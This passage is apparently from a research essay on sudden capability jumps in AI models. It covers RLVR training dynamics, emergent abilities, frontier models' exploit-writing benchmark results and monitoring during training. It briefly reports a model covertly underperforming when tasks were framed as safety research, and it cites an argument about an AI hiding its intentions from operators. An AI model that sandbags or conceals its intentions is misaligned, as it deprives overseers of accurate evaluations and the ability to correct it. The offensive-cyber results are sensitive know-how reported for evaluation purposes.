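Studies of models' internals also differ. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training mostly amplified existing features linked to reasoning, but that 13 features with no measurable link to reasoning before training had a clear one afterward. These results are compatible, since training can build one kind of representation while leaving another unchanged. The 13 features may also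 have developed from older components that the measure did not detect.

Much of the disagreement is about when an improvement counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves steps a model can already do until it can complete whole chains of them. Suppose training raises the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.9. On a ten-step task, the base model has a 22% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts, so the ability seems to exist already. On a twenty-step task, that chance is only 0.02%, while the trained model succeeds 12% of the time on a single attempt, so the same improvement looks like a new ability. For safety, the second case matters as much as a new skill would, because in practice nobody could have used the base model to do the task.

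### Composing known skills

A model might have every skill it needs for a task and still be unable to combine them. Yuan and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises their claim as holding when the model already has the individual skills, and reports an experiment whose results conflict with that claim.

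The problems in that experiment chained several calculations, with each result feeding into the next. Before reinforcement learning, one model had seen examples with two linked parts, and another had seen only the individual calculations. Reinforcement learning then trained both on chains of three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, while the second did not improve at all, even though it had the individual skills. The zero-success problem probably explains the difference. A model that never passes a result from one part to the next never completes a chain, so an outcome reward cannot teach it to pass results along.

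Other studies trained on separate skills and then tested combinations:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.
- Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with a single complication in each, such as gravity or a moving container. On unseen pairs of complications it then succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost zero.

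Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming than in mathematics because a model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new strategy. On this view, the ability to combine skills is itself a precursor to more complex capabilities, and models learn it during pretraining more often for code than for mathematics.

Training directly on combinations of skills works better than training on the skills separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems with two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combinations also improves the individual skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be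 enough for a model to combine them.

Models learn some ways of combining skills sooner than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) treated each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. They could also solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar tree shapes.

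### Tasks that the starting model never solves

The clearest test of unrewarded steps is a task on which the starting model always fails. Sun and colleagues built one from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about designing factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In the main set of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others. The starting model, which has 4 billion parameters, failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test puzzles), so its average success rate was very probably below about 0.02%.

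The researchers compared several ways of training the model. A program had to pass every test case to count as a solution, but some training methods also gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed.

| Training | Puzzles fully solved |
|---|---|
| Reward only for passing every test | No progress |
| Partial credit throughout | Below 0.01% |
| Partial credit first, then reward only for passing every test | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |
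| Basic puzzles, then related pattern puzzles, then the target | Nearly all |
| Basic puzzles, then equally hard number puzzles, then the target | Stuck at a low level |

The model therefore needed to be rewarded for something besides the full solution, but that did not have to be partial credit. The pattern puzzles worked as a substitute because they rewarded precursor skills in a different way. The number puzzles were about as hard but used other skills, so the content of the earlier tasks mattered. On a harder set of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

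The long flat stretch was not a period without reward. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have given the model about four successes per step to learn from. A simple model of learning produces the same shape. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and training follows the plain average reward, $p$ grows at a speed of

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

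One factor of $p(1-p)$ reflects the strength of the training signal, and the other reflects how much a signal of a given strength changes the success probability. Starting from a 0.1% success rate, half of the training time needed to reach 50% is spent getting from 0.1% to 0.2%. After 89% of that time, the success rate is only 1%. GRPO's scaling shortens this slow early phase but doesn't remove it.

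Training on a mixture of tasks can create a series of such plateaus. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a model trained on tasks of very different lengths masters the short ones first, scores near zero on the next length for a long time, and then improves rapidly. The short tasks play the same role as the lower terms in a staircase function.

Rewriting a problem in an easier format can also help a model solve it for the first time. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) used maths problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and found that training on them directly achieved little. The model was more accurate when the same problems were put into easier formats, and training on its successful attempts also improved its accuracy on the original format.

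### The cost of seeing only the outcome

Some theory suggests that outcome rewards are only modestly wasteful, although experiments like these make them look very wasteful. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, learning from outcome rewards takes more data than learning from process rewards by a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of steps. For learning from a fixed collection of attempts, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that the increase is one extra factor of the task's length. For a twenty-step task that factor is about 20, whereas a model that gets each step right half of the time needs about a million tries per success.

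The difference comes from the theorems' assumption that the data already cover good behaviour well enough. They therefore address how hard it is to work out which steps deserved the credit, but not how hard it is to find a success in the first place. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a complementary result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired behaviour well.

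Step-level feedback has a moderate advantage in training a grader, which involves no search for a first success. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) predicts that a grader for chains of $n$ steps needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples when it learns from outcomes alone as when it learns from step-level feedback. For 20 steps, the predicted ratio is 6.7 and the measured ratio was 4.8.

An outcome reward can even teach a model to follow individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for models that reason about whether a solution is correct, as long as they judge accurately and the outcome depends closely on the steps. A model may not learn to follow the steps if it can take a shortcut. For instance, if wrong solutions tended to be longer, it could earn the reward by judging length.

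### Where the precursors came from

In all the successful cases, something had rewarded the precursors before the reward for final answers could take effect. For R1-Zero, pretraining did this. DeepSeek writes that its base model had seen a large amount of text containing reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Even rare examples can be enough. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and checking appeared infrequently in 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, yet Qwen already did both before reinforcement learning. In the other cases, researchers rewarded the precursors by adding example solutions, partial credit or related puzzles.

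None of these experiments took a model from no success to mastery by rewarding only complete solutions to the target task. In the study of overtraining, some problems became solvable after the model had failed them in all eight attempts, but it may already have had a success rate of several percent on them. In ordinary training, a model also learns from the other problems in the mix. Once a model sometimes succeeds, though, it can learn long sequences of steps that nobody scored one by one.

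The more attempts a developer can run, the less often a model needs to succeed for training to work. If a model solves a task once in 100,000 tries, a group of 64 attempts has about a 0.06% chance of containing a success, but a million attempts would almost certainly produce several. A company with far more computing power may therefore be able to train a capability that an academic experiment could not, even with the same reward.

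## Test scores of frontier models, with hacking as the main case

Outsiders can rarely examine how a company trained its most capable models. They usually have test scores for one finished model and the next. A jump in scores can come from a change in the model or from how researchers score the test.

### Jumps that depend on the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed close to what random guessing would give over a wide range of model sizes, then rose steeply. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored almost zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

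One of their cases shows the risk of reading too much into a failure. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of understanding words in context. Its developers suggested that the task might need a different network design or kind of training. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major design change.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters $N$ grows, following $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with a negative $\alpha$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, then

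$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

which is the $p^k$ rule with a $p$ that rises smoothly as models grow. Plotted against model size, accuracy stays near zero and then climbs, and the climb comes later for longer answers.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way, because they give full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. If the model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous measure based on the squared error of that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

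Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The extra questions matter because a model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time gets only 0.24% of whole answers right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

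They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Finally, they produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, prediction error was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, in part because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance.

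A metric that gives little or no partial credit can still be the right one for judging danger, since an attacker gains little from a break-in that nearly works. Such a score may accurately reflect what a model can do in the world while revealing little about how the ability developed.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps remain even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining error fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, including word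 length and vocabulary. The sudden changes in BERT and the formation of induction heads also did not depend on pass-or-fail scoring.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks still show discontinuities when researchers change the metric, among them modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to pick out possible jumps in BIG-Bench. For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that rise with model size, the statistic is

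$$E = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

In the survey's example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The increases are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the denominator is 10 and $E$ is 8.5. A perfectly even climb would give 3. Although 8.5 is higher than that, it is below the threshold for a jump, even though most people would call the last increase a jump.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence that the underlying mechanism changed suddenly, but they did not rule out that some mechanisms do.

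### Identical training runs that end differently

Developers normally train a large model only once, so a jump from one model to the next could also be luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much luck matters by training small transformers of several sizes, 200 times per size. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

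At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. As the networks got larger, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

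Single training runs can be misleading. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a breakthrough, and a 12% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure, which looks as if the larger model had lost the ability. In both cases, the underlying success rate rose from 30% to 60%.

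The share of successful runs corresponds to potentiation in the replay experiments, but here the researchers varied the network's size rather than its ancestry.

There were real thresholds too. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. But most runs at those sizes still failed, so someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

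Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They replaced the top parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, and above 20%, they all scored roughly at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level every time on the 10% mixture.

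A score near zero on a four-option exam means the model did not answer in the required format. These models therefore suddenly gained mainly the ability to take a multiple-choice test, not the knowledge it tests. This may also explain part of the tipping point others have found on MMLU. The error on the training text showed no such split, so a developer could not have used it to tell which kind of run they had.

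These models were small or partly retrained, and repeating the experiment with a frontier model would be extremely expensive. Nobody knows how much of the difference between two commercial releases comes from luck.

### Mythos Preview's exploit scores

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a large jump in a dangerous ability. Carlini and colleagues compared it with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, at writing exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. The flaws were in the Firefox web browser, whose developers had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 and made substantial progress towards another 29.

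*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from two sets of tests that university researchers designed. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome, with the engine's protections switched on. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with the protections switched off and a limit of two hours per task.

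| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of programs in about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview was far better on every test, but the improvement looks more abrupt in some cases than in others. On ExploitGym, which had fewer obstacles, Opus 4.6 already had some success and Mythos Preview had about ten times as much. With the protections on, success rose from none of the flaws to about half of them.

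All four rows count only complete successes, so the scoring probably explains part of the abruptness. If both models had made 300 attempts on Firefox and an exploit took ten independent steps, a rise in the success rate per step from about 61% to 95% would be enough to explain the jump. That would still be a large improvement, because the model would fail about an eighth as often at each step. ExploitBench also records partial progress, and Opus 4.6 had already made some.

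### Coding skill as a rewarded precursor

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" these abilities, and that the general improvements behind them also make the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, which is consistent with a broad improvement.

If this account is right, hacking developed from coding, reasoning and autonomy, which training rewarded in their own right. To fix bugs or exploit them, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where the code's assumptions fail, run the program to check and keep going after failed attempts. So the case supports the weak claim that training need not reward a dangerous ability for its own sake, but not the strong claim that the ability appeared without rewarded steps.

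Hacking requires more than fixing bugs. In Avida, when an unrewarded function needed instructions that a rewarded one did not, selection did not preserve those extra instructions. A language model has an advantage because it may be able to work out some of what it lacks during the task, by trying something and observing the result. If so, training it to persist and experiment would also improve its performance on tasks that training never included.

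The word "explicitly" leaves some room for Beren's suspicion that Anthropic rewarded hacking directly. Ordinary collections of coding tasks may include security problems. Carlini and colleagues also point out that software can almost perfectly confirm memory errors, the main type of flaw they looked for. A developer could therefore use success at finding or exploiting flaws as an outcome reward. This makes Beren's explanation feasible but is not evidence that Anthropic used such a reward.

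If direct rewards produced the hacking skill, other developers could hope to avoid it by leaving those rewards out. If general coding ability produced it, they would have to give up some of the most commercially valuable training or accept the skill as a side effect. Lenski and colleagues could answer this kind of question in Avida by repeating evolution with certain rewards removed, but a comparable experiment on a frontier model would mean training it at least twice.

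### How far ahead of the trend

Comparing a new model with one earlier model from the same company can exaggerate a jump if other companies' models had already closed part of the gap. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index, fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025, and estimated how early each new model arrived relative to that line.

| Model | Months ahead of the trend | 90% interval |
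|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |

The intervals overlap, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend. Both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, so those benchmarks understated the gap between them. Harder tests released later showed a larger gap.

ExploitBench and a set of simulated networks were among the benchmarks that contributed most to the lead. Epoch AI scored both by average partial progress, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole lead. The lead is also much smaller than the jump from two exploits to 181 suggests. It is seven months, which means the model did in April what the trend would have predicted for about November.

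The index mostly measures exploiting known flaws, and the evidence on finding new ones is much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview became available to selected partners. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

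Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence for this. The first is a report by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The second comes from the developers of curl, a heavily inspected data-transfer tool, who had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. For most other software, the clearer improvement was that the model raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better.

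### Doubling times and a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then outpaced that faster trend.

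After a year, models would handle tasks 2.8 times as long if the length doubled every 8 months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. Whether a new model counts as a jump therefore depends partly on which trend it is compared against, and the estimated doubling time had changed greatly in three months.

The tests can't show how far the new models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a strict limit on how much text it could process. The institute had human completion times for only some of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one earlier model keeps the 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend before April.

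AISI also built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports ten attempts by each of two models:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |

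The average number of steps completed rose by little more than a third, while complete attacks, which had not been seen before, became fairly common. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models had the same true chance of completing the attack, a gap of three successes would occur about one time in five. The increase in steps is better evidence of improvement, but the complete attacks are more relevant to the danger.

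A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. These results suggest that the ability kept improving between checkpoints of what the public saw as a single model. They also make it less likely that Mythos Preview's performance came from a lucky training run, since another company's model matched the first version on the 32-step network.

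Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI tested, so a model's score depends on how many tokens the tester allows. The test networks were also easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders, the model started with network access, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks without help, but they don't show whether it could succeed against a well-defended one.

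### Later models and the cryptography findings

The next model in the family, Mythos 5, brought a smaller improvement when Anthropic released it in June 2026. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the Mythos line, reached 16.6%. Irregular release dates could produce a large step followed by a modest one even if progress inside the company were steady.

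In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful security capabilities to trusted testers at first. A model just below a threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it, so crossing one is not evidence of a sudden change.

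The results in cryptography are more surprising. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. The finding took about 60 hours of work and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model also made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result affected software in use. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

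The work on AES also shows that a model can score low on a task it is able to do. In its first runs, with the original instructions, Mythos Preview concluded that nobody could improve on the existing results and did not seriously try. It succeeded after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

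Their statement doesn't cover how they trained these models, so it is unclear whether they rewarded work on cryptography directly or whether the ability followed from training in mathematics and coding. The second is plausible because Anthropic linked its July results to language models' progress in research mathematics, but nothing public confirms it for the December findings. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the ability appeared. Two companies made such findings within months of each other, which suggests that the cause was not a lucky run at one of them.

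### Christiano's argument from human evolution

Whether jumps like these should be expected is part of an older debate about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Some people expect a very sudden change because something similar happened in human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are closely related, yet only humans build power stations. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this comparison is misleading. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument. It runs roughly as follows:

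1. Evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making tools, doing science or passing on culture.
2. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore go unused for a long time.
3. What evolution selects for can change, and abilities that it had neglected can then improve quickly.
4. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they will make the simple improvements as they find them, and usefulness will rise fairly smoothly.

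The argument allows some abilities to improve unevenly. Christiano observed that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them. If Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, hacking was such a feature, and an irregular jump in hacking ability is compatible with his view.

His view also implies that abilities developers do pursue, such as software engineering, should have stayed closer to their trend. Some evidence supports this. Using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, AISI estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded and every 4 months if it is included. Adding the model therefore barely changed the software trend, whereas the model was well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. But this comparison is weak, because a single new model can't change a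 fitted trend much, and METR and AISI tested somewhat different sets of models.

If Beren is right and Anthropic rewarded hacking directly, the case is slight evidence against Christiano's view, because an ability that developers were optimising for would still have jumped. But Christiano argued that the world would see years of increasingly powerful AI before the most powerful systems, and a seven-month lead on one skill is compatible with that.

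A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* defends Christiano's argument by narrowing it to whether AI developers would overlook simple changes that greatly improve an ability. The commenter accepts that simple changes very probably could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since humans did evolve. Many people are looking for such changes in hacking, including security companies, governments and the developers' own testers. If nobody is trying to improve or measure an ability, a simple change is more likely to go unnoticed until a model has already acquired it. Christiano's argument is therefore least reassuring about the dangerous abilities that developers do not pursue.

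In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, accepted that a slightly weaker system usually exists before a powerful one, but denied that its effects must be only slightly smaller. Perhaps an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it produced no useful power. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would have reason to behave very differently from one that could hide all of them.

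He also argued that optimisation does not guarantee smoothness. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke with the earlier trend in programs that play the board game Go, even though people had worked on such programs for years and, in his view, AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing technology. Even if evolution was not selecting for technology, it produced humans through relatively few genetic changes, which suggests to him that small design changes can sometimes bring very general abilities. Pope, who attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, would deny that the human case supports this conclusion about AI training.

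Yudkowsky's point about thresholds fits the hacking results well. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps does not give an attacker useful control of half the network, and most of the danger comes with the last few steps. But developers could test weaker versions first. Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the simulated attack, and an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5. Yudkowsky's argument explains why a small improvement can have a large effect, but it does not show that the improvement must be large or that developers could not have predicted it.

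## What monitoring during training can detect

Developers can predict such a jump only if they measure something that changes before the final score does. They can score the separate stages of a task, test how easily a checkpoint learns an ability, or look inside the network for components that the ability needs.

### Scoring the stages of an attack

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack on Chrome's engine into 16 achievements, grouped in five tiers. The model receives a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, then has 300 turns to write a working attack. Each turn consists of one round of reasoning and one action. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

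| Tier | What the attack must do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger | Make the faulty version crash or behave differently from the fixed one | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Engine | Gain control over data inside the engine's protected memory | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| General | Reach memory outside the protected area | 0 | 2 | 21 |
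| Control | Redirect the program or run the attacker's own code | 0 | 1 | 18 |

The grading software checks each achievement directly. For instance, it tests whether an attack can read memory by hiding a random number and checking whether the attack returns it. It repeats the test with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an address. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 flaws, or 21 counting runs with extra prompts.

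Partial scores rise before the rate of full success does because the early tiers need fewer things to go right. Suppose a model passes each of the five tiers with probability $q$, once it has passed the one before. It then passes $q + q^2 + \dots + q^5$ tiers on average, but fully succeeds with probability only $q^5$.

| Chance of passing each tier | Average number of tiers reached | Full successes expected on 41 flaws |
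|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 13 |

The average number of tiers more than doubles between the first two rows, but a tester who counted only full successes would probably see at most two.

The real models followed this pattern. Cheng and colleagues report that every language model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the engine tier. A developer who had run ExploitBench on Opus 4.6 would have seen progress on the middle tiers before any model completed an attack. Nobody could have done so at the time, because no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

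The partial scores would not have shown how far the next model would get. Opus 4.7 reached the engine tier on 12 flaws and got no further on any of them. If the flaws were equally hard, 12 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22% at the next step. Mythos Preview took that step on 21 of 35 flaws, or 60%.

A company training a frontier model could afford to run such a test on many checkpoints. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000.

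The scores also depend on the test's set-up. When Lee and Brumley's software prompted models to keep going or to submit what they had, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the engine tier rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter security tests to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A model may also score below its ability without such a limit. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when researchers framed the work as safety research and about 16% when they framed it as capabilities research.

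### Routes that a fixed list would miss

Stage-by-stage tests depend on the designers knowing the stages. This would have been a problem in Avida, because no single simpler function was present in the parent of every program that first performed EQU. An observer who watched for one particular function as a warning would have missed some populations that were about to evolve EQU.

ExploitBench has a similar weakness. Some of the flaws it covers are in the part of the engine that translates web code into machine instructions while a page is running. These flaws rarely cause a crash but make the translator produce wrong instructions, which the checks on the trigger tier usually don't detect. Mythos Preview still developed complete attacks from three of them, so a low trigger score would be weak evidence that a model cannot exploit such flaws.

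In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn skills in a fixed order during pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as making that change and then putting the result in capitals. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

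Different models passed the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But only 54 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its parts had the expected order. In 19, the model passed the combined task before one of its parts, and in 3, before both.

Some of these reversals may be testing errors, because a model can have a component and still fail the test for it, for example if the prompt is confusing. The reversals would still be a problem for monitoring, since developers have to rely on the same kind of tests. A low score on one precursor is therefore little reassurance, though high scores on many precursors are a reason to look more closely.

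Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, using how similarly the model represents other tasks internally. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks, the typical error grew by about 14 percentage points of accuracy, so knowing how the simple tasks develop was not enough to predict the combined task. The method also has to extract the new task's representation from prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can't give advance warning of an ability that no available model has.

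### Probing a checkpoint with fine-tuning

A developer can instead test how close a model is to an ability by training it on the task a little. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. Their method extrapolates in the other direction:

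1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data for the task.
2. For each amount of data, find the pretraining error at which scores start to rise above guessing.
3. Fit a curve to the way this point shifts as the amount of data changes.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

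If $L$ is a model's pretraining error and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, the two parts of the fit are

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, and $E(D)$ is the error below which the ability appears. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. Without fine-tuning, nearly all of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored no better than guessing. On the MMLU exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the point of emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power that the ability required. On tests of common sense and grammar, they needed models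 trained with about half.

Within a single training run, computing power grows in proportion to the amount of text processed, so with a fourfold lead a developer could in principle see an ability coming from a checkpoint a quarter of the way to it. With a twofold lead, the warning would come halfway. But if the developer's next model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, a forecast made from the last model won't cover the whole increase.

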